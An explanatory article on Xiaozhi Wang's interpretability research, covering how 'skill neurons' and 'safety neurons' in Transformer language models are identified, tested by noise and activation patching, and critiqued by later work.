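# Xiaozhi Wang on skill neurons and safety neurons in language models

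## Xiaozhi Wang's career and what he means by a neuron

Xiaozhi Wang (王晓智) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in China. He studies large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. These models write text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. His main subject is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behavior by how its internal parts work. The smallest parts he examines are neurons, simple units that each output one number. A model has tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

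Wang's work on neurons centers on two claims. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) claimed that some single neurons carry a recognizable skill. They reported that after a model is lightly adapted to a task, such as telling favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones, the output of one such "skill neuron" predicts the right answer about as well as the whole adapted model does. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) claimed that roughly 5% of a model's neurons, the "safety neurons", can account for most of the safe behavior that safety training adds. Wang shared first authorship with Kaiyue Wen on the 2022 paper and with Jianhui Chen on the 2024 paper.

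### Career and earlier research

Wang has spent nearly all of his career at Tsinghua University. He started a bachelor's degree in computer science there in 2016 and within a few months joined the university's natural language processing group as a research assistant to Juanzi Li and Zhiyuan Liu, according to Mila, the Montreal AI institute where he interned with Jian Tang in the summer of 2019. He finished the degree in 2020 and went straight into a PhD under Li, which he completed in June 2025. Tsinghua lists a visit to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign from February to August 2024. Since August 2025 he has been an assistant professor at Tsinghua's Shenzhen International Graduate School.

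Research on neurons is a fairly small part of Wang's output. Of the twelve selected publications that Tsinghua University (2025) posted that August, six are about extracting events from text. The list includes the skill-neuron paper but not the safety-neuron paper.

The earlier work is mostly about how to get knowledge out of text, how to put it into a model, and how to measure what a model has. *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) provides training and test data for event detection, the task of finding the word that signals an event and naming the event's type. In "Bill Gates founded Microsoft in 1975", the word is "founded". Human annotators marked 118,732 event mentions of 168 types in 4,480 Wikipedia documents. The standard dataset until then, ACE 2005, had 5,349 mentions of 33 types. *KEPLER* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) trains one model on both ordinary text with some words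 hidden and a knowledge graph, which stores facts in the form "entity, relation, entity". The model turns the written description of each entity into a vector, and training arranges the vectors so that adding the relation's vector to the first entity's gives a result near the second entity's. The team assembled a graph for this, Wikidata5M, with 4,594,485 entities and 20,624,575 facts. *KoLA* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests models' knowledge of the world with 19 tasks on four levels, from recalling a fact, through understanding and applying it, to writing a plausible continuation of a story. Some of the tasks used articles less than about three months old, which the models were unlikely to have met in training. Of the 28 models tested, GPT-4 came first overall in September 2023, 2.33 standard deviations above the group's average, and GPT-3.5-turbo came second at 1.34. Far stronger models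 have since replaced both.

One KoLA result relates to the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness or ability that comes with training a model to behave well. Wang returned to this question in his work on safety neurons. Among models without instruction training, bigger models recalled more facts, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between size and recall. Among instruction-trained models, the correlation was only 0.34. Yu and colleagues read this as a possible sign of the alignment tax. The evidence is thin because the two groups were different mixes of models, so the drop could have many causes, and the correlations do not compare each model with its own tuned version. KoLA's score tables do allow a few such comparisons, and they suggest the opposite. FLAN-UL2 scored higher on recall than UL2, the model it was tuned from, and the 130-billion-parameter ChatGLM scored higher than GLM.

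### Research aims and public views

According to Tsinghua University, Wang now wants to understand the mechanisms inside large models and use that understanding to change how people design, train and evaluate them. Examples include architectures in which only a few units are active at a time, and using a model's internal states to choose training data or judge the model. The stated goal is to improve the "knowledge, efficiency, safety, and autonomy of large models". Safety is one of several aims, and many safety researchers would be somewhat cautious about another, autonomy.

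Chen and colleagues are a little more specific in the safety-neuron paper. They note that models remain highly vulnerable to malicious attacks even after safety training, and they hope that understanding the mechanism will help others design more robust training methods. This is an engineering motive and does not commit Wang to a position on how dangerous AI may become. Searches in English and Chinese found no talk or interview by him on AI risk or governance, so any account of his opinions on those subjects would be guesswork.

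### The feed-forward layer and its neurons

Researchers in this field use the word "neuron" loosely, and Wang's results hold only for his sense of it. Understanding that sense requires following a token through the model.

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a design from 2017. A Transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers. In RoBERTa-base, the 2019 model in which Wang looked for skill neurons, *d* is 768. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in RoBERTa-base, and each layer has two parts. Self-attention lets a token's vector take in information from the vectors of other tokens. The feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector instead of replacing it, so that the vector accumulates contributions as it moves up the stack. Chen and colleagues write one layer, with the normalization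 steps left out, as

h′ = h + MHA(h) + MLP(h + MHA(h))

where h is the vector that enters, h′ the vector that leaves, MHA the attention part and MLP (for "multilayer perceptron") another name for the feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

Wang's neurons sit in the middle of the feed-forward network. Its formula in the skill-neuron paper is

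FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ + b₁)V + b₂

Here x is the token's vector. K and V are tables of trained numbers, each with *m* rows of *d* entries, and b₁ and b₂ are trained offsets. The computation runs as follows. The network compares x with every row of K by multiplying the two entry by entry and summing the products, then adds the offset for that row. It puts each of the *m* resulting numbers through the activation function f, a fixed curve that squashes most negative values to zero or close to it. This gives *m* numbers, a₁ to aₘ. Each of them then scales the matching row of V, and the network adds up the scaled rows:

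FFN(x) = a₁V₁ + a₂V₂ + … + aₘVₘ + b₂

Wang and colleagues define the i-th neuron of the layer by its two rows of weights, Kᵢ and Vᵢ, and call aᵢ its activation. The incoming weights Kᵢ determine what the neuron responds to, and the outgoing weights Vᵢ determine what it adds to the token's vector when it responds.

For example, suppose *d* = 2, x is (1, 2), the neuron's incoming weights are (0.5, 1) and its offset is −1. The sum is 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1.5, and an activation function that sets negative values to zero leaves it unchanged. If the outgoing weights are (2, −1), the neuron adds 1.5 × (2, −1) = (3, −1.5) to the token's vector. The weights are the same for every token, but the activation can change. If the sum were negative for another token, the activation would be zero and the neuron would add nothing.

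RoBERTa-base has 3,072 such neurons in each layer, 36,864 in all. Wang looked in the feed-forward networks partly because they hold about two-thirds of the weights in a Transformer's layers, and partly because earlier researchers had already found a good deal of information in them.

The models in the safety-neuron paper, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, use a newer "gated" version:

MLP(x) = W_downᵀ(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

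Each neuron now has two sets of incoming weights. Only one set feeds the activation function σ, and the network multiplies the two results number by number (⊙). Chen and colleagues take this product, just before the multiplication by W_down, as the neuron's activation. The neuron's outgoing weights, previously Vᵢ, are now its row of W_down. By this count the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has about 352,000 neurons. Because the second factor can be negative, a neuron can now have a large negative activation and push the token's vector in the direction opposite to its outgoing weights.

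### Other meanings, and whether the neuron is a good unit

Some researchers use "neuron" for what Wang calls an activation. Others, as Wang and colleagues point out, mean one dimension of the vector that a layer outputs, which is one of 768 numbers in RoBERTa-base. Each of those numbers mixes thousands of contributions, because every neuron in Wang's sense in that layer can add to it, and so can attention. Wang wanted to know how skills are spread over the model's fixed parameters, and a unit with its own weights suits that purpose better. But a finding about neurons in one sense does not carry over to the other, so papers whose findings about "safety neurons" seem to conflict may be about different units.

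A neuron of Wang's kind also processes only one token position at a time, so it cannot compare tokens; attention does that. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) concludes that neurons cannot directly detect which word of a request is harmful, and can only transform and stabilize safety signals already present in the vector. This is slightly too strong, since a neuron can respond to an alarming word at that word's own position. But when the harm lies in a combination of innocent words, attention has to combine information from those words first, so safety neurons can be at most part of the mechanism.

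A deeper doubt is whether single neurons mean anything. Many respond to inputs with no obvious connection. A famous one in an image-recognition model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to store than neurons, so it packs unrelated concepts together. Much of the field therefore stopped studying single neurons and trained second models, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

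In 2026 researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this retreat was a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata blamed the early image model's confusing neurons on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools, and proposed as a working hypothesis that most neurons can be understood directly. The reception was mixed. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

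In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The group includes Cammarata and defines a neuron much as Wang does. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using the description, another model could distinguish a passage that would activate the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Random text is easy to rule out, so a second test is probably more informative. In that test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Some neurons, however, had several unrelated functions.

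These results support Wang's choice of unit. Several other groups were studying feed-forward neurons when he chose it in 2022, and the turn to sparse autoencoders came the year after. But his own claims don't depend on results this strong. A skill neuron only has to track the answer to a task, and a safety neuron only has to change with safety training and affect how safe the answers are. Either could also have other functions.

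### The three stages of training

A model's neurons get their weights from training, which for a modern chatbot usually has three stages. In pre-training, developers have the model predict hidden or upcoming tokens in a large body of text and adjust its weights to reduce the errors. In instruction training, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, they train it further on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. In safety training, they use people's judgments of better and worse answers to steer it away from harmful ones.

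There are two common ways to do the last step. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the chatbot to score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers. Chen and colleagues chose DPO because it needs less computation and is more stable. They found safety neurons by comparing two versions of the same model, one after instruction training (the SFT model) and one after safety training as well (the DPO model). RoBERTa-base, the model used to find skill neurons, was only pre-trained. Its developers hid some of the words in ordinary text and trained it to fill them in, but they had not trained it to classify film reviews.

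## Skill neurons: how they are found, tested and used

RoBERTa-base had only been pre-trained, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt it to each task before they could look for the neurons involved in that task. To avoid changing the neurons, they used prompt tuning, which leaves all the model's weights unchanged.

### Prompt tuning

In prompt tuning, researchers put extra vectors, called soft prompts, in front of the sentence's token vectors and train only the extra ones. Training adjusts the numbers in these vectors, which don't correspond to words, until the frozen model gives the right answers.

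Wang and colleagues used 127 soft prompts of 768 numbers each. For film reviews, they gave the model the soft prompts, a review and one hidden word, and trained the soft prompts to make "Positive" or "Negative" the model's top prediction for the hidden word. The training adjusted 97,536 numbers, less than a thousandth as many as the 110 million in the model. With these soft prompts, the model correctly classified 91.8% of the examples in SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews.

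Soft prompts also give researchers fixed positions at which to measure a neuron's activation. The words differ between reviews, but the soft prompts are always there, and each can take in information from the whole review through attention. A neuron's activation at a soft prompt can therefore reflect the whole review, even though the neuron processes only that position. Older methods took a neuron's average or maximum activation over the sentence's own words. When the team tried those methods on the same model, they found hardly any highly predictive neurons.

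### Scoring a neuron

Take a task with two labels, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and consider one neuron N at one soft prompt p. The first step is to run all the training sentences through the model and average the neuron's activation at p. This average is the baseline. The next step uses a separate set of validation sentences. An activation above the baseline counts as a guess of "positive", and any other activation counts as "negative". The share of correct guesses is the accuracy, Acc(N, p). The neuron's predictivity at that soft prompt is

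Pred(N, p) = max(Acc(N, p), 1 − Acc(N, p))

The second term accounts for neurons that are reliably wrong. If the guesses are right for only 8 of 100 sentences, the accuracy is 0.08, but reversing every guess would make 92 of them right, so the predictivity is 0.92. Such a neuron is more active on negative reviews. The lowest possible score is 0.5, and a useless neuron scores about that.

Each neuron now has 127 scores, one per soft prompt, and the method keeps the best. The team repeated the whole procedure five times from new random starting points, and averaged:

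Pred(N) = (1/5) × the sum, over the five runs, of the highest Pred(N, p) in that run

If the best scores in the five runs are 0.92, 0.90, 0.91, 0.93 and 0.89, the neuron's final predictivity is 0.91. The top neurons in the resulting ranking are the skill neurons. Different experiments use different shares of the ranking.

Picking the best of so many neurons and positions slightly overstates its accuracy. But with 13,470 validation sentences for SST-2, luck should add no more than a percentage point or two.

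Tasks with three labels, such as MNLI, need an extra step. In MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The team split this into two yes-or-no questions, found the top neuron for each, and trained a small classifier on the two neurons' activations.

### How well single neurons predict

The table gives the main accuracies, in percent, that Wang and colleagues reported. The last three columns belong to later experiments.

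| Task | Prompt-tuned model | Top neuron(s) | Top neuron(s), untrained soft prompts | Top neuron(s), randomly initialized model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.8 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 52.8 | 89.3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 91.6 | 92.0 | 76.7 | 58.0 | 87.6 |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 69.0 |
| MNLI (relation of two sentences) | 76.8 | 74.7 | 39.8 | 32.2 | 70.0 |
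| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 85.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 54.3 | 81.0 |
| AG News (topic) | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 62.7 | 99.8 |
| DBpedia (topic) | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 60.9 | 99.0 |

On all five two-label tasks, one neuron does about as well as the whole model. This is striking for the film reviews and QNLI, but less so for the two topic tasks, because the team had reduced each to an easy pair. They cut one from 4 topics to business and sports news, and the other from 14 topics to companies and athletes.

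The team wrote that skill neurons perform comparably to prompt tuning on all seven tasks, but TweetEval is an exception, with skill neurons scoring 56.0%, far below prompt tuning's 70.0%. Their score is also not far above the 48.3% that a program would get by always answering "neutral". *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (2019), which describes the original dataset, counts 5,937 neutral tweets among the 12,284 in the test set.

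To check whether these neurons merely react to words like "awful", the team listed the words most closely related to the top SST-2 neuron, by its weights and by its average activation. They concluded that the words convey no sentiment, but the lists include "sham", "bogus", "unnatural" and "repression", which weakens that conclusion. They had better evidence that the neurons do more than help the model produce the words "Positive" and "Negative". When they replaced these with random label words, the ranking of neurons hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.87.

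### Whether the model uses its skill neurons

A neuron's predictivity score depends only on its activation. A neuron could therefore track sentiment perfectly and still have no effect on the answer, either because its outgoing weights are close to zero or because later layers do not use its output.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this is a practical problem. They studied neurons in the other sense, the 768 dimensions of a layer's output, mainly in the multilingual model M-BERT. They ranked the dimensions in three ways by how much they reveal about a grammatical attribute such as tense. Then they altered the top dimensions to see whether the model's output changed in that attribute alone, for example from "sleeps" to "slept". The ranking that was best for reading an attribute from a few dimensions was generally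 the worst for changing it. The simplest ranking, by the difference between the average values for each label, usually did worse than the others at reading the attribute but better at changing it.

The result also depended on how the dimensions were changed. For Spanish gender in one layer, setting the top 50 dimensions to zero produced errors in only 1% of words, and none of those errors was the right word in the wrong gender. When the researchers instead moved those dimensions toward their average values for the opposite gender, 49% of words came out wrong, and 37% were the right word in the wrong gender.

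Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons they found. Disturbing every neuron separately would have taken too much computation, so they ranked neurons by how predictive they were and then disturbed them in groups. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the neurons' activations, starting with the most predictive and working down the ranking. On every task, accuracy fell much faster than when they disturbed neurons in random order. When they ranked neurons by an older "selectivity index" instead, noise in the top neurons reduced accuracy no more than noise in random ones.

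They also disturbed neurons in order of how predictive they were for another task. Accuracy on TweetEval fell much more when the order came from the film-review tasks than when it came from tasks of a different type. The rankings were also more alike for tasks of the same type. I think this comparison is more informative than the one with random neurons. Highly predictive neurons might sit in places where noise does more harm whatever the task, but that would not explain why sentiment neurons matter most for sentiment tasks.

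The noise test therefore answers a good part of Antverg and Belinkov's objection, but only for groups of neurons. Some of the top neurons may contribute to the model's predictions while others only correlate with them. The test also shows only that noise makes the model worse, not that raising a neuron's activation turns a negative prediction into a positive one, which is closer to what the experiment with Spanish gender tested.

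*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, September 2026) found that 45 to 62 of 9,216 output dimensions were enough to tell AI-written from human text with 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy. Copying the values of selected dimensions from AI text into human text flipped a classifier's prediction at least ten times as often as copying random ones, but still in only 1% to 8% of cases. Replacing the selected dimensions' values with their averages left accuracy largely intact because other dimensions carried the same information.

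In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) looked for feed-forward neurons whose activity indicates that a model is giving a false answer. Of the 22 they selected in Google's Gemma 3 4B, 19 correlated strongly with neurons they had not selected. Their selection method tends to pick arbitrarily among near-duplicates. Wang, who also studies feed-forward neurons, scores each one separately, so near-duplicates should all rank high. This avoids the arbitrary choice, but it also means the top neuron for a task may not be essential.

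### Adversarial text

Ackermann and Ohmer (2023) repeated the work independently in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*. They found skill neurons in RoBERTa-base again and also in T5-base, which has an encoder for the input and a separate decoder for the output, though they searched only the encoder. They set activations to zero instead of adding noise, and zeroing skill neurons again hurt performance much more than zeroing random ones.

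They then tested the models on adversarial text, which is altered slightly to make a model err while keeping the meaning. On QNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 45.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and T5's fell from 92.4% to 60.1%. In T5, the same neurons tended to be predictive on ordinary and adversarial text, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.84 across three tasks. In RoBERTa, the correlations were close to zero, and disabling the skill neurons found on ordinary text hurt performance on adversarial text no more than disabling random neurons.

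This suggests that an attack may work by stopping the relevant skill neurons from responding as usual. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the adversarial text was developed against RoBERTa and similar models.

In the experiment, some neurons also predicted the adversarial labels better than the model did. This is partly trivial, since predictivity cannot fall below 0.5 and RoBERTa's accuracy did. But the best neurons were also more accurate than the model even when their guesses were not reversed. Ackermann and Ohmer inferred that some highly predictive neurons may not be skill neurons, because the model does not rely on them.

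### Whether the skills come from pre-training

Prompt tuning doesn't change the neurons' weights, so in one sense skill neurons come from pre-training. It is less clear whether they already track the task or whether the trained soft prompts make them do so by giving the model carefully chosen inputs.

Wang and colleagues repeated the search with random, untrained soft prompts. On SST-2, the top neuron reached 78.1% accuracy, compared with 52.8% in a model with random weights. With ordinary written prompts, the top neuron reached 83.3%. So the pre-trained model already had neurons that separate positive reviews from negative ones, and prompt tuning made the separation sharper. This is even clearer in the topic tasks.

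On TweetEval, the trained model scored 48.2% and the random one 48.3%, no better than always answering "neutral". On MNLI, the trained model scored 39.8%, not much above the 33.3% expected from guessing and far below the 74.7% reached with trained soft prompts. For these two tasks, the experiment gives little reason to think that single neurons tracked the answer before tuning.

The team also tested the skill neurons in models adapted with adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model, and with BitFit, which trains only the model's bias terms. Neither method uses soft prompts. Adding noise to the skill neurons that the team had found with soft prompts again did more damage than adding noise to random neurons. The neurons' importance is therefore not just a product of prompt tuning, although BitFit does change the bias terms that feed into their activations.

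Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, tracked neurons through pre-training. Wang was a co-author who mainly edited the text. The team measured each neuron's highest activation in a sentence, without using soft prompts. They tested 576 narrow abilities. Of these, 529 involved telling two senses of a word apart, 39 involved recognizing true facts of a certain kind, and 8 were classification tasks. In both T5 and Switch Transformer, the best neurons did much better than the best neurons in randomly initialized copies. This supports the pre-training claim more directly than the random soft prompts do.

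They mainly asked whether neurons with the same function cluster together. Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its feed-forward layers are split into groups of neurons called "experts", and each token passes through only one expert in each of these layers. T5 has no experts, so the researchers sorted its neurons into experts after training, without changing what the model computes. They then counted the experts that held more neurons specialized in a function than chance was likely to produce. For classification tasks, such experts made up 12.0% of the total in T5, against 0.7% when they grouped the neurons at random. In Switch Transformer the figures were 21.9% and 0.3%.

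Adding noise to about 3% of T5's experts, all in the last four layers, reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. When the researchers disturbed more than 6% of the neurons in those layers, adding noise to whole experts reduced accuracy more than adding it to the same number of individually top-ranked neurons. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the neurons in an expert work together. The evidence that experts affect performance was weaker for Switch Transformer. After further training, a version restricted to the relevant experts averaged 74.45 on a set of language tasks, compared with 72.78 for a version restricted to other experts.

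The ranking of experts by ability settled after about 15% of pre-training, while the ranking of single neurons took about 75%. An average over many neurons is naturally steadier than one neuron, but the experts also settled faster than random groups. It seems that functions are roughly divided among the experts early, while individual neurons keep changing functions within that division for most of pre-training.

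### Pruning and prompt transfer

If a task depends on few neurons, a model that does only that task should not need the rest. Wang and colleagues kept the top 2% of skill neurons active in the upper nine of RoBERTa's twelve layers and fixed the others at their baseline activations. Each fixed neuron adds the same vector for every input, so they could add these vectors to the layer's offset and delete the neurons. The pruned model had 66.6% of the original parameters and ran 1.32 to 1.38 times as fast on a single processor.

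Accuracy fell from 76.8% to 70.0% on MNLI and from 85.7% to 81.0% on QNLI, but it fell by only one point on TweetEval and rose by one point on AG News. The team gave no figures for a model that keeps a random 2% of neurons, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining accuracy depends on choosing skill neurons.

*SelectInfer* (2026) uses a similar idea to run larger models on small devices, loading only the neurons a task needs. It selects the most active 40% of neurons instead of the most predictive. The selected sets overlapped by 58.6% to 69.5% between batches of prompts from the same task, but by only 24% to 26% between tasks.

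The other use is to predict whether soft prompts trained for one task will work on another. In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021), Wang, Yusheng Su and others found that soft prompts transferred better between tasks when the sets of neurons they activated overlapped more. When Wang and colleagues later restricted the comparison to the top 20% of skill neurons for the target task, the average rank correlation between overlap and successful transfer rose from 0.53 to 0.71.

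### Beyond one model and classification

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence covered only one model, English text, classification tasks and feed-forward neurons. Others have since studied more models and tasks. Besides the work on T5, *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2024) reports experiments on task-specific neurons in Llama-2-7b and Bloom-7b1, which each have about 7 billion parameters, and includes tasks that require writing text.

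In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the method's two labels with any number that describes an example, such as the size of the model's error. They then looked for neurons whose activation correlates with that number. They tried this on a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5.

The most interesting case was multiple-choice arithmetic, where the only label the researchers gave the method was the model's own error. One neuron stood out. The ten questions on which it was least active were all multiplications that can be answered from the last digit alone. For 56510 × 52373, for instance, one only needs to find the option that ends in 0. The researchers had not known about this shortcut before they examined the neuron. They did not test whether the model uses it, and they described their results as correlational.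 In this respect the 2025 paper is weaker than the 2022 one, which included the noise test.

### Editing facts through neurons

Another project that Wang co-authored does take outgoing weights into account. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, presented a method called FiNE for changing a single fact in a model, for example that the next Olympic host city is Los Angeles instead of Tokyo. The method scores each neuron by

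contribution to a token = activation × the effect of the outgoing weights on that token's score

If a neuron has an activation of 2 and its outgoing weights raise the score of "Tokyo" by 0.5 per unit of activation, it contributes 1 to that score. FiNE picks the neurons that contribute most, about 20 per fact, and trains a small addition to their outgoing weights until the model gives the new answer. It does not edit the last few layers, because changes there damage the model's fluency.

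In Llama 3, FiNE made the intended change in 100% of cases, compared with 99.4% for ROME, a well-known earlier method. The methods differed more in their effect on other facts about the same subject, which stayed unchanged 90.5% of the time with FiNE and 41.9% with ROME. ROME changes tens of millions of weights, compared with tens of thousands for FiNE. Neither method did much to help the model get the logical consequences of a new fact right. It got 21.7% of these right before any edit and 22.4% after an edit with FiNE.

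Pan and colleagues also ran FiNE on randomly chosen neurons. The edits still succeeded 100% of the time in Llama 3, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model had stored the fact. Choosing the right neurons helped when a question used another name for the subject: 89.6% of answers were correct, compared with 79.0% for random neurons. But even with random neurons, other facts about the subject stayed intact 84.1% of the time. So most of FiNE's advantage over ROME on that measure seems to come from changing so few weights, and only a small part from finding the right ones.

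## Safety neurons: how they are found and what they say about the alignment tax

The skill-neuron method only works for tasks with a few fixed labels, and safety training provides none. Its effects appear in long, free-form answers. A model can refuse in many ways, and it can also start politely and then say something dangerous. Chen and colleagues therefore compared two models instead of two labels, looking for the neurons that behave most differently in the SFT model and the DPO model. They then tested whether those differences make answers safer.

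Their paper has two versions, and some of the numbers differ. The 2024 version covers Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The team revised it for the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* and added a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B.

### The change score

The SFT model first writes an answer to a prompt. The researchers then run both models on that same prompt and answer, and record every neuron's activation at each step of the answer. Using one text for both models matters, because activations would differ anyway if the words did. For one neuron, the change score is

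Change score = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_T²) / T)

where T is the number of answer tokens across all prompts and d is the difference between the neuron's activations in the two models at one token. Suppose an answer has four tokens and the differences are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The squares add up to 0.06, their average is 0.015, and the square root is about 0.12. Squaring prevents positive and negative differences from canceling out, and it gives large differences more weight.

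In the 2024 version, the team used 200 prompts from HH-Harmless, a set of conversations in which people tried to draw harmful answers from a model. This gave about 40,000 activations per neuron. They ranked the neurons by change score and, in their main experiments, took the top 20,000 as safety neurons. That is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

The cutoff is a choice, not a natural boundary. In Llama 2, only 876 neurons had a change score above 0.1, while the threshold for safety neurons was around 0.035. The count also depends on the definition. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that are consistently crucial for handling harmful requests and put them at less than 1%.

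A high change score shows that safety training affected a neuron, but the neuron may still have no effect on safety. Like predictivity, the score ignores the neuron's outgoing weights. It also favors neurons that were already strongly active. For example, a 10% increase in an activation of 2 is a difference of 0.2, while a 50% increase in an activation of 0.1 is a difference of only 0.05.

### Dynamic activation patching

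To find out what the neurons cause, Chen and colleagues copied their activations from the DPO model into the SFT model while the SFT model was writing. Ordinary activation patching does this for a single output token. An answer of a hundred tokens needs a new copy at every step, which is why they call their method dynamic:

1. The DPO model processes the user's request, and the researchers store the activations of the chosen neurons.
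2. The SFT model processes the same request. The researchers overwrite the activations of those neurons with the stored ones and leave all other neurons alone.
3. The SFT model produces one token, which the researchers add to the text.
4. Both models process the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

The DPO model only supplies its activations on the text that the patched model has written so far. If the patched model's answers become about as safe as the DPO model's own, the chosen neurons are enough to reproduce the effect of safety training. The procedure is a test rather than a practical way to make a model safe, because it requires running a safety-trained copy of the model alongside, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation.

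### Why the training method matters

Copying activations between models only makes sense if each neuron has the same function in both. Ordinary training changes all the weights, so a neuron might come to respond to different things or add something different to the token's vector. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using (IA)³, a lightweight training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns factors by which to multiply activations, and they applied it only in the feed-forward networks. A factor of 1.2, for example, makes a neuron's contribution 20% stronger.

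Wang and colleagues used (IA)³ for both stages of training. Instruction training used ShareGPT, a collection of about 110,000 conversations between people and chatbots, and safety training used about 42,500 pairs of answers from HH-Harmless. In the 2024 version of the paper, (IA)³ trained only 0.005% as many parameters as full training would, or about one per neuron in Llama 2.

The SFT and DPO models differ only in how strongly their feed-forward neurons are scaled. This makes the comparison clean, but it also means that copying the activations of all the neurons would have to reproduce the DPO model exactly. Because the researchers did not train the attention weights, the experiment cannot show that safety training works through feed-forward neurons rather than attention. It can show that a small share of the neurons is enough. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that developers often train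 all of a model's weights, and say they do not know how this would affect safety neurons.

### How much safety the neurons restore

The team measured safety with a cost model, trained by other researchers to rate how harmful an answer is. In the 2024 version's two examples from Llama 2's SFT model, a list of pranks to play on a senile person scored 23.4 and a refusal to help steal an ambulance scored −19.6. The scores agreed fairly well with GPT-4's ratings of the same answers, with a correlation of −0.77 (negative because GPT-4 gave safer answers higher marks).

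Both abstracts report that patching about 5% of neurons restores over 90% of safety performance. The cost scores allow a check:

Recovery = (patched − SFT) / (DPO − SFT)

If the SFT model scores −2, the DPO model −12 and the patched model −11, patching has recovered 9 points of the 10-point gap between the SFT and DPO models, or 90%. By this formula, the 2024 scores for Llama 2 give a recovery of about 102% on BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, so the patched model was slightly safer than the DPO model. On HarmBench, a set of requests for specific harmful acts, recovery was only about 81%.

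According to an online summary of the 2025 version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, recovery ranged from 68% to 101% across four SFT models and four benchmarks. It exceeded 90% in only three of the sixteen cases, so "over 90%" describes the best results rather than typical ones. The average was 83%, which is still a lot to recover with one neuron in twenty.

Patching random neurons had much less effect. In another 2024 test, the team patched blocks of 20,000 neurons from progressively lower in the ranking, and the benefit fell quickly. These controls show that the change score identifies neurons that matter for safety. Chen and colleagues also report that patching did not harm the models' general ability.

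The team also patched base models, which had only been pre-trained, but the effect was usually smaller. On BeaverTails in 2024, the patched Llama 2 base model scored −7.2, while the patched SFT model scored −12.0. Much of this gap comes from the choice of neurons. The main experiment used neurons that differed between the SFT and DPO models, even when patching the base model. When the researchers instead picked neurons by comparing the base and DPO models on the base model's own answers, the patched base model reached −10.4. Its average over four benchmarks improved from −6.4 to −9.1, close to the patched SFT model's −9.9.

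They also tested whether they needed to measure activations during the answer. Neurons chosen from activations at the last token of the prompt worked nearly as well in Llama 2's SFT model, with an average cost score of −9.5, but hardly worked in the base model, where the average was about 0.1. Earlier studies had mostly measured activations on the prompt, and this result suggests that doing so can miss neurons that matter once a model starts generating text.

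### What kind of neurons they are

In 2024, Chen and colleagues repeated the training five times with different random seeds. The sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%, and their rankings correlated above 0.95. They concluded that safety neurons already exist in the pre-trained model and that safety training uses them. The design helps explain the overlap, since every run began with the same weights and could only scale the same neurons up or down. The result rules out random variation in training as the source of the safety neurons, but a different dataset or training method might still select others.

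The safety neurons in Llama 2 and Mistral were spread over many layers but most common in the later ones, while those in Gemma were mostly in the first and last layers.

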